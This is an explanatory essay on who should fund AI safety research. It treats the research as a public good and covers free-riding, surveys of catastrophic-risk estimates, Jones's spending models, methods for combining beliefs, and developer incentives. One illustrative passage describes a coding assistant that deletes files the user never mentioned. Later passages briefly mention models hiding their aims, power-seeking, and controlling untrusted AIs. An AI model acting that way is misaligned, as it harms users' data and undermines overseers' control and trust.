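# Who should fund AI safety research when people disagree about acceptable risk

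## AI safety research as a public good

AI safety research is meant to reduce the harm that AI systems may do, including loss of human control over them and catastrophic misuse, such as help with making a biological weapon. Capability research is meant to make AI systems more able, whatever its effect on safety. Large AI companies do both, and the two compete for the same computers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a company that must divide its computing power among capability research, paying customers and safety research, which it describes as building knowledge that lowers later hazard.

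Most of the people whom safety research protects will never pay for it. Economists call goods of this kind public goods, and writers on AI have used the theory for about a decade. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) drew on experience from climate policy, nuclear safety and global health to assess how useful the theory is for advanced AI.

### What is public about it

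The term "AI safety research" covers very different kinds of work. In interpretability research, a university group might find a way to break a language model's internal activity into parts that a person can recognise and name, then post the method and code online. Several laboratories and a government institute might write a common set of tasks to test whether a new model could help a beginner make a pathogen or break into a hospital's network. A company might discover that its coding assistant sometimes deletes files the user never mentioned, and spend a month retraining the assistant until it stops.

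A public good is non-rivalrous, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can easily be shut out from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* illustrates these properties with two neighbours, Bob and Sally. Rice is rivalrous because Sally cannot eat a grain that Bob has eaten. A streetlight is non-excludable because Bob cannot stop Sally from seeing by it, even if he paid for it. National defence, a common textbook example, has both properties.

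The interpretability method comes close to being a public good, because one laboratory's use of it leaves no less for others, and nobody can take it back once it is online. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts scientific ideas in general as public goods unless a patent protects them, but it distinguishes the idea of a steam engine, which is public, from any particular engine, which is private. Blomquist and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI. The knowledge that research produces often behaves like a public good, but the computing power, money and specialised staff it requires are scarce, and whoever controls them can withhold them.

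The shared test is nearly as public. Any developer can run it without preventing others from using it, but if its questions leak into training data, a model may answer from memory, which spoils the test for everyone. The test's owners can also withhold the most hazardous questions, and may have good reason to.

The company can, however, withhold the repair to the coding assistant from anyone who does not buy the product. The repair is strictly a "club good", because one more customer takes nothing from the rest, but for funding purposes it is largely private, because the people who benefit are customers and the company can charge them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) shows this in a theoretical model. Business customers bear costs when a model misbehaves, so they will pay more for access to a safer one, and the provider invests in safety to collect the higher fee. This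 incentive is weaker when the fault hurts people who are not customers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a system that produces intimate images of people without their consent. The people harmed may not be customers, so the company has less reason to pay for a remedy.

None of these examples is a pure public good, and few things are. Paul Samuelson, the American economist who gave the theory its modern form in two papers in 1954 and 1955, faced this objection immediately. Stephen Enke pointed out that highways, hospitals and police protection all get worse when more people use them, and Samuelson agreed that many real cases are partly public and partly private, as Hammond recounts in *The Economist as Social Physician*.

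The reduction in risk that safety research can bring about is also a public good in the full sense. If a test leads a developer to hold back a model that would have helped someone start an epidemic, everyone is spared the epidemic, including people who have never heard of the test. But a published method protects people only once a developer acts on it.

### Free-riding and the efficient level

Free-riding means benefiting from a public good while leaving others to pay for it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Bob and Sally would each pay up to 100 for a radio station that costs 150. If they split the bill, each gains 25. If Sally builds it alone, she loses 50 and Bob gains 100, and vice versa. Each does better by not contributing, whatever the other does, so neither contributes and the station isn't built.

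An example with three people shows how much research there should be. Ana, Ben and Cora can buy safety studies at $90 each, an unrealistically low price that keeps the numbers simple. The table gives each person's willingness to pay, which is the most they would pay for the reduction in risk from one more study. The amounts fall with each study because the most useful one is done first.

| | Ana | Ben | Cora | All three | Cost |
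|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study | $25 | $50 | $100 | $175 | $90 |
| Second study | $15 | $40 | $80 | $135 | $90 |
| Third study | $5 | $20 | $70 | $95 | $90 |
| Fourth study | $0 | $10 | $50 | $60 | $90 |

The efficient level is the amount at which the total benefit to everybody of one more unit equals its cost. Studies can't be bought in fractions, so the three should keep buying as long as the next study is worth more than $90 to them combined. They should therefore buy three studies, which are worth $405 in total and cost $270, a gain of $135. A fourth would cost $90 and bring $60 in benefits.

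For a good that comes in small units, the rule is an equation. Write *X* for the amount of research, *v* for what each person would pay for a little more of it, and *c* for what a little more costs:

*v*(Ana, *X*) + *v*(Ben, *X*) + *v*(Cora, *X*) = *c*

With bread, each person buys until another loaf is worth only its price to them, and total consumption is the sum of what everyone eats. A public good has a single amount for everyone, so Samuelson's condition adds up people's valuations instead. Samuelson stated the difference in a line of his 1955 paper, which KEI's *Social Goods* reproduces: each person's consumption of a public good equals the total. He did not claim to have discovered the adding-up of valuations. Hammond traces it to earlier writers on public finance, whom Samuelson named in his opening sentence.

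If the three are left to decide for themselves, Cora buys the first study, which is worth $100 to her, and Ana and Ben benefit for free. She does not buy the second, which is worth $80 to her, and neither of the others values it at anything near its price. The group stops at one study and forgoes a gain of $50. Ben could offer $10 towards the second study and still be well ahead. Among three acquaintances he might, but he might equally claim not to care about safety studies and wait to see whether Cora buys it herself. Because people can hide what a public good is worth to them, Samuelson thought that no decentralised method, including voting, could find the right amount. Hammond remarks that Samuelson offered no workable alternative. A tax office that wanted to buy exactly three studies would need the values in the table, which Ana, Ben and Cora have reasons to misreport.

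People free-ride less than this reasoning predicts. In laboratory games where students divide money between themselves and a common pot, total contributions typically lie between 40% and 60% of what would be best for the group, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Contributions fall when the players repeat the game, though never to zero. So voluntary payment would probably fund some research, but too little.

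For AI in particular, the case rests more on reasoning than on measurement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the incentive to rely on others' safety spending, and notes that countries benefit when others restrict dangerous capabilities but prefer to keep their own advantages. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research is probably undersupplied because, as with basic research generally, the costs come early and do not depend on how many people use the result, and much of the benefit goes to others. It says only that one should "strongly suspect" a shortfall, which seems about right.

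### Paying for research and carrying it out

Whether economists count a good as public has little to do with who supplies it. In the nineteenth century, ships could steer by British lighthouses without paying the keeper, but shipowners often financed the lights through dues they paid in port. Ports could turn ships away, so the charge for the lights, a public good, was attached to the use of the port, a private one.

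AI developers, taxpayers and donors are the main sources of money for AI safety research, and any of them can pay for work that others do. A company, a national science agency or a philanthropist could fund a university group to develop an interpretability method, and the method would be just as public in each case. A state can hire a private firm to write safety tests, or a donor can support an institute that does only that. Who does the research affects its quality and whom the public trusts, while the source of the money determines whether anyone pays against their will and who decides how much research is done.

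Some arrangements combine a government mandate with developers' money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers a law that would require AI developers to carry insurance through a mutual company or a joint association, which could then finance safety research for all its members. A similar question arises within a single company when safety needs more computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* discusses whether that computing power should come from customers or from capability research.

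### Whose effort counts

Safety research done in one country can protect people in all the others, but no world government exists to tax them for it. Whether such global public goods get supplied depends a good deal on whose effort counts, and Barrett (2007) classifies them this way in *Why cooperate?*. Some depend on the single best effort, as when one country deflects an asteroid and the whole planet is safe. Others, such as eradicating a disease, depend on the weakest link, because one country that lets the virus circulate can undo everybody else's work. Others depend on the total effort, and the standard example is the climate, where every country's emissions count.

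AI Impacts (2016) applied Barrett's scheme to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It classed the technical problems of safety, chiefly how to control such a system and give it acceptable values, as single best effort, alongside asteroid defence. That is fairly good news, since one country may find the work worth doing for its own benefit. AI Impacts expected a serious attempt, provided that governments were not racing each other. It was more pessimistic about a second problem, that whoever controls the system might keep the benefits. Avoiding this calls for mutual restraint, another of Barrett's classes, in which the good consists of every country holding back. The analysis assumed that governments would lead the development of AI, though AI Impacts acknowledged that companies were leading it, as they still are.

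Blomquist and colleagues apply the weakest-link and total-effort classes to AI, which the essay did not do. They agree with the essay that a breakthrough in a field such as formal verification (mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified) would be a single best effort, and they say common standards for safety assessment need many contributors. Their weakest-link example is basic safety measures wherever anyone builds or runs AI, because an unsafe system in one place can endanger people everywhere.

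This has two implications for funding. First, the single best effort may still be too small. In the example above, Cora's effort gives the group one study when it should have three. Second, research and protection can be different classes of public good. One laboratory can discover a method on behalf of the world, but if a careless developer ignores it, the protection is only as good as that developer's habits. Research funding pays for the discovery, but getting every developer to use it may take regulation or commercial pressure, whoever funded the research.

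### For and against the label

In September 2024, scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, called on governments to recognise AI safety as a global public good. Blomquist and colleagues examine what would happen if governments did so, but decline to recommend a policy.

The case for calling AI safety research a public good is mostly the free-rider argument. A company bears the whole cost of a safety measure but gets only part of the benefit, so markets will tend to supply too little. The label gives governments a reason to spend and to coordinate, and it points to existing institutions for health and the climate. A large state may also gain so much from safety that it pays regardless of what others do, as Cora pays for her first study.

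Some critics worry that calling AI safety research a public good spreads responsibility for it so widely that no one acts, even though a handful of companies and states build the most advanced systems. This problem seems to come from using the term too broadly rather than from the economics. Clean air is also a public good, and governments still make polluters pay.

 The objection has more force against the phrase as a slogan than against the theory behind it.

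A second worry is that a developer may make fewer safety advances if everyone expects it to pay for them and then give them away. Countries that use AI but do not build it complain that safety requirements written elsewhere could slow their access to it, much as poorer countries feared that limits on emissions would hold back their industry.

The hardest problem is that sharing safety work can spread dangerous knowledge. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which a better understanding of how a model works helps its overseers but may also help someone build a more powerful and riskier system. They classify incident reporting, monitoring tools and shutdown mechanisms as separable from capabilities work, and research on aligning advanced systems with human intentions as entangled with it. But their classification is inconsistent. Interpretability is their example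 of entanglement, yet they later list it among the tools that might credibly be separated, and they put frameworks for evaluating models in both categories.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives more specific cases. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, improves both safety and performance. Tests for chemical, biological or nuclear capabilities involve information relevant to national security, which a partner could leak. Blomquist and colleagues suggest using trusted intermediaries and selective disclosure to share the protective part of a finding more widely than the hazardous part.

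This kind of secrecy limits who can use the knowledge, but not who is protected by it. If five laboratories and two governments keep to themselves a test of whether an AI model can help make pathogens, and the test works, people outside the group are as safe as those inside it and still have little reason to help pay for it.

People cannot each choose their own amount of a public good. A country's citizens all get the same level of defence from its army, whatever level each would have preferred. Similarly, if three safety studies go ahead, Ana, Ben and Cora all live with the risk that remains, though the third study is worth $5 to Ana and $70 to Cora. Whoever funds the research has to decide how much to buy and who should pay for it, even though the people it protects want different amounts.

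## What people disagree about, and what each would pay

Cora may value the third study more than Ana does because she thinks a catastrophe is more likely. Even if they agree on the odds, Ana may value it less because she has an illness that AI might help cure and doesn't want AI development delayed, or because she doubts that this study would make anyone safer. Acceptable risk is the probability of a given harm that a person would tolerate in return for the benefits that come with it, so people can agree on how dangerous AI is and still disagree about what risk is acceptable.

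### Kinds of disagreement

The most visible disagreement is over probability. Two people who would both refuse a 5% chance of catastrophe will still disagree about AI if one puts the chance at 0.01% and the other at 10%. In principle, evidence could bring their estimates closer, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes to estimate from.

People also differ in what they hope to get from AI and how soon they want it. Safety research can delay the benefits, since a developer may hold a model back until the researchers finish. Someone who expects AI to cure cancers will think more people will die if it arrives a year later, while someone who expects little more than better chatbots gives up almost nothing by waiting.

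People also differ in their aversion to risk. If two people are offered a large rise in living standards with a small chance of death, one may accept and the other refuse, even if they agree on the odds and the size of the gain. Economists usually describe this difference by how fast extra consumption loses value as a person gets richer.

How much a person cares about future generations matters too, because extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent anyone from being born later. Someone who cares only about people alive now can treat a 1% chance that everybody dies like any other 1% chance of dying, but someone who also cares about later generations will think it far worse.

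People who agree on all of this may still disagree about the research. A person who fears AI greatly may refuse to pay for interpretability work because they think it will come too late, or that it mostly helps developers build stronger systems. Anyone who looked only at what people pay would mistake this person for someone who isn't worried about AI.

### What surveys have found

Published guesses at the probability that AI will destroy humanity, often called p(doom), range from effectively zero, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 10% for this century, and figures of 10% to 25% that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned. On the forecasting site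 Metaculus, as of March 2026, AI accounted for about 3 percentage points of the mean estimated probability of human extinction by 2100.

Famous people are a poor guide to what most researchers think. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, reports that the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and that the means were above 10%. Much of the arithmetic below also comes from that paper. A mean above the median usually indicates that a minority gave very high answers.

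O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking for probabilities at all. They think such questions treat researchers as forecasters and hide how uncertain and varied their views are. In June and July 2024 they surveyed 4,260 researchers who had published AI papers, asking, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. Another 4% named alignment and control, and a different reader might have counted some of those answers as existential risk.

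The 3% and the median of 5% or more can both be right. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The open question records what people worry about most, so it doesn't measure how likely they think a catastrophe is. Anyone deciding how much to pay for safety needs at least a rough view of that likelihood.

O'Donovan and colleagues also compared the researchers they surveyed with the British public, using a national survey from 2023. Among researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Among the public, the figures were 57% and 28%. Both groups chose the same top three harms: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They differed more over benefits. More than a third of the public did not think AI could improve people's lives, compared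 with fewer than 1% of researchers. The comparison is rough, since the researchers came from 92 countries and only 7.6% of those invited replied.

Many people think AI carries both large risks and large benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% held this view, compared with 21% of the public. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 and found mixed views, much as in 2022. Republicans and Democrats differed over whether to trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, but they were not polarised over AI itself.

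Americans agree more about rules. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute poll of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, found that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach, and that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. But support for an off switch doesn't show what anyone would give up to have one, because a person who puts the danger at 0.1% and one who puts it at 10% could both say yes.

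Field's survey best shows how the different kinds of disagreement are related. He asked 111 AI experts to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The standard deviation in the table measures the spread of answers, and the last three columns give each group's mean.

| Statement | Agree | Standard deviation | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
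| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.19 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.32 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 1.13 | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 1.18 | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Field describes two camps. One sees AI as a controllable tool, tends to think the risks are overstated, and wants highly capable AI sooner. The other expects advanced AI to develop drives of its own and wants more caution. But the camps overlap, since at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. Few people in any group thought safety work was a waste of time, so the disagreement seems to be more about the danger than about the usefulness of research.

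The least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Field takes this as a reason to explain the ideas better, which may be right, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. His sample is also small. One in ten of the people he contacted replied, and about ten of those at most were safety researchers, largely from a single fellowship programme.

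### How much risk a person would accept

How far can aversion to risk and hopes for medicine move a person's acceptable risk? Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which a journal published in 2024, considers a single choice. Without advanced AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. With it, consumption grows by 10% a year, but there is a one-time chance that everyone dies at the start. The acceptable risk is the chance at which the two options are equally good:

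acceptable risk = 1 − (well-being without AI ÷ well-being with AI if all goes well)

Jones calculated this for different degrees of risk aversion, first assuming that AI would only speed up growth and then that it would also halve the death rate.

| Risk aversion | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

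With risk aversion of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, so enough growth can make up for a one-in-three chance of extinction. With risk aversion of 2, well-being has a ceiling. Jones assumes that a year of life in the United States is worth about six years of average consumption, which puts well-being today at 6 on a scale that stops at 7. Infinite consumption could add only one point, and ordinary growth would bring part of that anyway. A person promised infinite consumption at once would therefore accept a risk of no more than 7.1%.

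This ceiling does not apply to longer life. Halving the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Someone who expects this from AI is weighing one risk of death against another, and it matters little to them whether they die of cancer or of AI. Two people with a risk aversion of 2 who both put the danger at 10% would therefore disagree about going ahead if only one of them expected the medical gains.

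Poorer people would accept more danger for the same rate of growth, because they value a year of life at a smaller multiple of what they consume in a year. If risk aversion is 2, that multiple is 2.5 for someone who consumes half the average and 13 for someone who consumes twice the average.

Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the risk a person accepts. For the person with a risk aversion of 2 who hopes for infinite consumption, giving later generations much more weight lowers the accepted risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because there is more to lose. If AI would also halve the death rate, the same change raises the accepted risk from 30% to 91%, because all those later people would live longer too. Hardly anybody would accept a 91% chance of extinction, so the figure is better evidence against using the model with such settings than for taking the risk. Jones notes that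 many people would not see a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, and that this could lower the figures.

In Jones's model, safety cannot improve while people wait. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* adds a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, and assumes AI would raise growth to 30% a year. In most versions of the calculation, the pause was not worthwhile because it delayed the benefits. It was worthwhile only when risk aversion was low and either the future counted heavily or the pause achieved the larger cut in risk. The possible gains, up to about 3% of the value of the future, were larger than the losses of around 0.4%. So even people who agree that a pause would make AI safer can disagree about whether to have one.

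### How much a person would pay

Jones's 2025 paper takes it for granted that somebody will develop the technology and asks how much to spend on making it safer. Imagine a country of identical people. Each has income *y*, spends *x* of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, *c* = *y* − *x*. The probability of extinction, δ(*x*), falls as everyone spends more. If the catastrophe does not happen, each person enjoys a future worth *V*, which they discount by a factor β because it comes later. Each then wants the *x* that makes this sum as large as possible, where *u* is the well-being that consumption brings:

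*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) β*V*

At the best *x*, one more dollar does as much good when people consume it as when they spend it on safety. In symbols, with a prime for the effect of a small increase:

*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) β*V*

Now multiply both sides by *x* and divide them by *u*′(*c*)*c*:

*x*/*c* = [−δ′(*x*)*x*/δ(*x*)] × δ(*x*) × [β*V*/(*u*′(*c*)*c*)]

If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, *x*/*c* is the same as *s*/(1 − *s*). In words, the rule is:

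*s*/(1 − *s*) = (percentage fall in risk per 1% more spending) × (risk) × (value of remaining life in years of consumption)

For the value of life, Jones uses the $10 million at which US government agencies commonly value one when they write safety rules. Average consumption was about $56,000 in 2023, so a life is worth about 180 years of it. He takes a 1% risk over the next two decades as a reasonable benchmark. For the effect of spending, he supposes that 1% more money would lower the risk by 0.01% of itself, which would take a risk of 1% down to 0.9999%. The result is:

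0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

This equals *s*/(1 − *s*), which is close to *s* when *s* is small, so the person would want to spend about 1.8% of income. Jones regards this as a low estimate. The 0.01 is the least well supported of the three numbers, because he offers it as plausible and nobody has measured it.

His fuller model replaces the 0.01 with a curve. Half of the 1% risk cannot be removed, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest, lowering the risk to 0.75%. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years before the danger comes. This is far above 1.8%, mainly because spending is much more effective in the fuller model. At the best level, a 1% increase in spending lowers the remaining risk by about 0.28% of its value. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes at a time.

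| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2 |
| The danger is 5 years away | 16.9 |
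| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 |

More effective research can lower the optimal level of spending. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, optimal spending is lower than in the baseline because most of the work is soon complete.

In the fuller model, it can also be best to spend nothing. At a risk of 0.1%, for example, the first dollar does less good than the consumption it displaces. Jones ran the model 10 million times, drawing the risk at random from between 0% and 2% and varying the other main assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33% of the runs and at least 1% in 65%. Modest differences in assumptions can therefore lead one person to spend nothing and another to spend a tenth of national income.

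All these figures cover everything that might reduce the risk. Besides safety research, Jones mentions slowing AI down and concentrating on narrow uses such as medicine, so a person who wants to spend 1.8% of income on safety might want only part of it to go to research. The model also assumes that everyone is alike.

### Seven people and one share

Suppose instead that the country consists of seven people with equal incomes. They agree that a life is worth 180 years of consumption and that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. They disagree only about how large the risk is, and they must all pay the same share of income. Jones's simple rule gives the share that each would choose for everyone.

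| Risk the person believes in | 0.01 × risk × 180 | Preferred share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01% | 0.018% | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 0.18% | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 9% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 18% | 15% |

The numbers are illustrative. Serious people have published estimates near both ends of this range, but no survey has found these seven views held in equal numbers. In Jones's fuller model, people at 0.01% and 0.1% would prefer to pay nothing, while those at 0.5% and 1% would choose to pay 8.3% and 15.8%. The simple rule makes the disagreement easier to follow, though it probably understates how much the more worried people would want to pay.

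Each preferred share depends on everyone else paying it too. The person at 1% wants all seven to give 1.8% of their incomes but might give much less if the other six gave nothing.

Two people can prefer the same share for different reasons. If an eighth person put the risk at 1% but valued a life at $5 million, the rule would give 0.9%, the same as for the person who puts the risk at 0.5% and values a life at $10 million. Evidence that the risk is 0.5% would change the eighth person's preferred share but not the other person's.

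If the group has to settle on one share, it could average the seven beliefs. The mean is about 2.4%, which gives a share of about 4.1% under the rule. Five of the seven would think this too much. The share also depends heavily on the most worried person, whose belief is 10%. Without that person, the mean belief falls to 1.1% and the share to 1.9%.

### Combining beliefs and values

There is a good argument for 4.1% if the seven differ only in their beliefs. It is the common share that maximizes the sum of their expected well-being, with each person's calculated from their own beliefs. The argument fails if they also want different things, as real people do.

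Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, looked for a way to combine the beliefs and values of people who differ in both. They required that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on their values. If every member held the same belief, the group had to hold it too. The group also had to satisfy the Pareto condition, which means never choosing one option when every member would prefer another. They proved that the only way to combine beliefs that meets all these requirements is to adopt one person's beliefs and ignore everyone else's. A group that averages its members' beliefs will sometimes reject an option that all of them prefer.

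Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, blame the Pareto condition, and explain why with a duel. Two gentlemen agree to fight at dawn, though either can still back out. Each counts winning as 1, losing (and so dying) as −5, and calling off the duel as 0. Each is also 85% sure that he will win, so he expects to gain:

0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1

Both therefore prefer to fight, but they cannot both be right about who will win. If they agreed that the chances were even, each would expect to lose 2 and the duel would not happen. Gilboa and colleagues call agreement of this kind, which depends on conflicting beliefs, "spurious unanimity". They argue that it gives society no reason to approve of the duel, though they do not claim that society should stop it.

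A vote on funding interpretability research could go the same way. One voter dreads more capable AI and is sure the research will only make AI safer. Another wants more capable AI as soon as possible, thinks safety measures are a nuisance, and is sure the research will speed up progress. Both vote to fund it. If each would mind being wrong as much as the duellists mind losing, they could not both vote yes if they agreed about what the research does.

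Gilboa and colleagues therefore apply the Pareto condition only to choices where everyone agrees on the probabilities. This makes it possible again to combine people's values and beliefs. The group's values must be a weighted sum of its members' values, and its beliefs a weighted average of their beliefs. The theorem does not fix the weights, so counting each of the seven people equally is a separate decision. Someone who thinks AI researchers know more than the public, or that safety researchers know more than other AI researchers, would choose different weights.

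The restricted condition also has critics. For example, *Bayesian social aggregation* (*Theoretical Economics*, 2024) points out that people may hold different private information. The condition might then require society to follow a preference that everyone shares now but would drop if they pooled what they knew.

People also disagree about which kind of average to use. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, asks what a group must do to behave like one rational person, including when it learns something new. He concludes that it should combine values in the ordinary way but combine beliefs geometrically, by multiplying the probabilities instead of adding them. Anything multiplied by zero is zero, so if one of the seven people sees no risk, the group's belief and its spending both fall to zero. Without that person, the geometric average of the other six is about 0.55%, which gives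 a preferred share of 1.0%, while the ordinary average is 2.8%, which gives 4.7%.

Dietrich's conclusion depends on the idea that a group should reach the same belief whether it combines opinions before or after new evidence arrives. Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, disputes this with an example about an epidemic. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance of no outbreak and a 10% chance of a mild one, while Bob is certain there will be a severe one. When they learn that an outbreak has begun, Alice becomes certain it is mild and Bob remains certain it is severe. Someone who meets them only now might trust them equally, but someone who heard their earlier forecasts has good reason to trust Alice less, because she thought an outbreak unlikely. Averaging the earlier forecasts with equal weight and then updating on the news gives Alice's view a weight of only 1 in 11.

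Yang shows that ordinary averaging is compatible with a weaker version of the requirement, which covers cases where the forecasters' earlier opinions do not reveal that one of them is less reliable. The example seems strong for AI, where people's forecasts have a track record that a group should want to use. It favours 4.1% over zero for the seven people, provided that they have no reason yet to trust some of them more than others.

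## Funding by AI developers

An AI developer's safety budget comes from its customers and investors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in October 2026 when it applied to sell shares to the public. It earned $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, much of it from businesses that use Claude to write software and do office work, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. Its investors include Amazon and Google, which also sell it computing power and compete with it.

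Based on the figures in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on running models for customers and another 19 cents on marketing and on fees to partners who resell Claude. Research and everything else cost more than the remaining 66 cents, leaving an operating loss of about 4 cents per dollar, which investors' money covered.

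Managers then divide the research budget, and outsiders can't trace the money past this point. Anthropic treats its computing power as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides it among uses. Someone still gives something up for the safety team's share. Customers may pay more or get less service, investors may earn less, or capability research may slow down.

### Safety work that pays for itself

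The developer recovers the cost of repairing the coding assistant because businesses will pay more for a model that behaves well. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025).

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also be profitable. A chatbot that explained how to make a bomb would drive away other customers, and the victims might sue. Anthropic warns investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause, according to CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Fixing a model also costs more after release. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's warning that it may have to withdraw or retrain models already in use "at significant expense".

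Economists call the share of an investment's value that the investor can keep its "appropriability". A developer can keep most of the value of making its model reliable, because reliability protects the customers who pay for it. It keeps much less of the value of research that rivals can copy or that prevents harm to people other than its customers. If it publishes a way to detect that a model is hiding its aims, rivals can use the method too, so it gains no safety advantage over them. Few customers will pay extra for a model because it is less likely to help somebody start an epidemic on another continent.

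A developer can stop competitors from copying its detection method by keeping it secret, and can still advertise a safer model. But the public benefits less, because the method then protects people only from that developer's models.

AI developers have one commercial reason to give safety methods away. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any advanced AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if its own models were not at fault, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Each developer therefore benefits when the others are careful. Rivals also get part of the benefit of a developer's own care, so this gives each developer a reason to share some methods, but not enough of them.

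### What three companies published

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviews the safety research that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Delaney, Guest and Williams read through the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers whose first author worked at one of the three. They kept the 80 papers about developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and put each in the one category that fitted best.

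| Area | Aim | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even where people find it hard to judge | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internal workings into concepts people understand | 19 |
| Robustness | Improve a model's worst behaviour on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Find out whether models seek power, and inhibit it | 3 |
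| Honest AI | Make models report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove a model's ability to do dangerous tasks | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Create small examples of deceptive AI on which to test remedies | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting with each other | 0 |
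| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the damage a model could do if it did not share its developer's aims | 0 |

Delaney and colleagues then asked whether each kind of work would improve a company's reputation with customers and recruits, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. The largest category does well by these measures, since training on human feedback also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to insult users. Regulation could encourage interpretability work, since many governments were considering requiring companies to explain decisions made by AI.

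They identified three areas with few or no papers where they did not expect companies' incentives to improve much: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. They thought these areas might progress slowly without help from governments, philanthropists or universities. Control of untrusted AIs also had no papers, but they left it off the list, so they evidently expected companies to have more reason to work on it in future.

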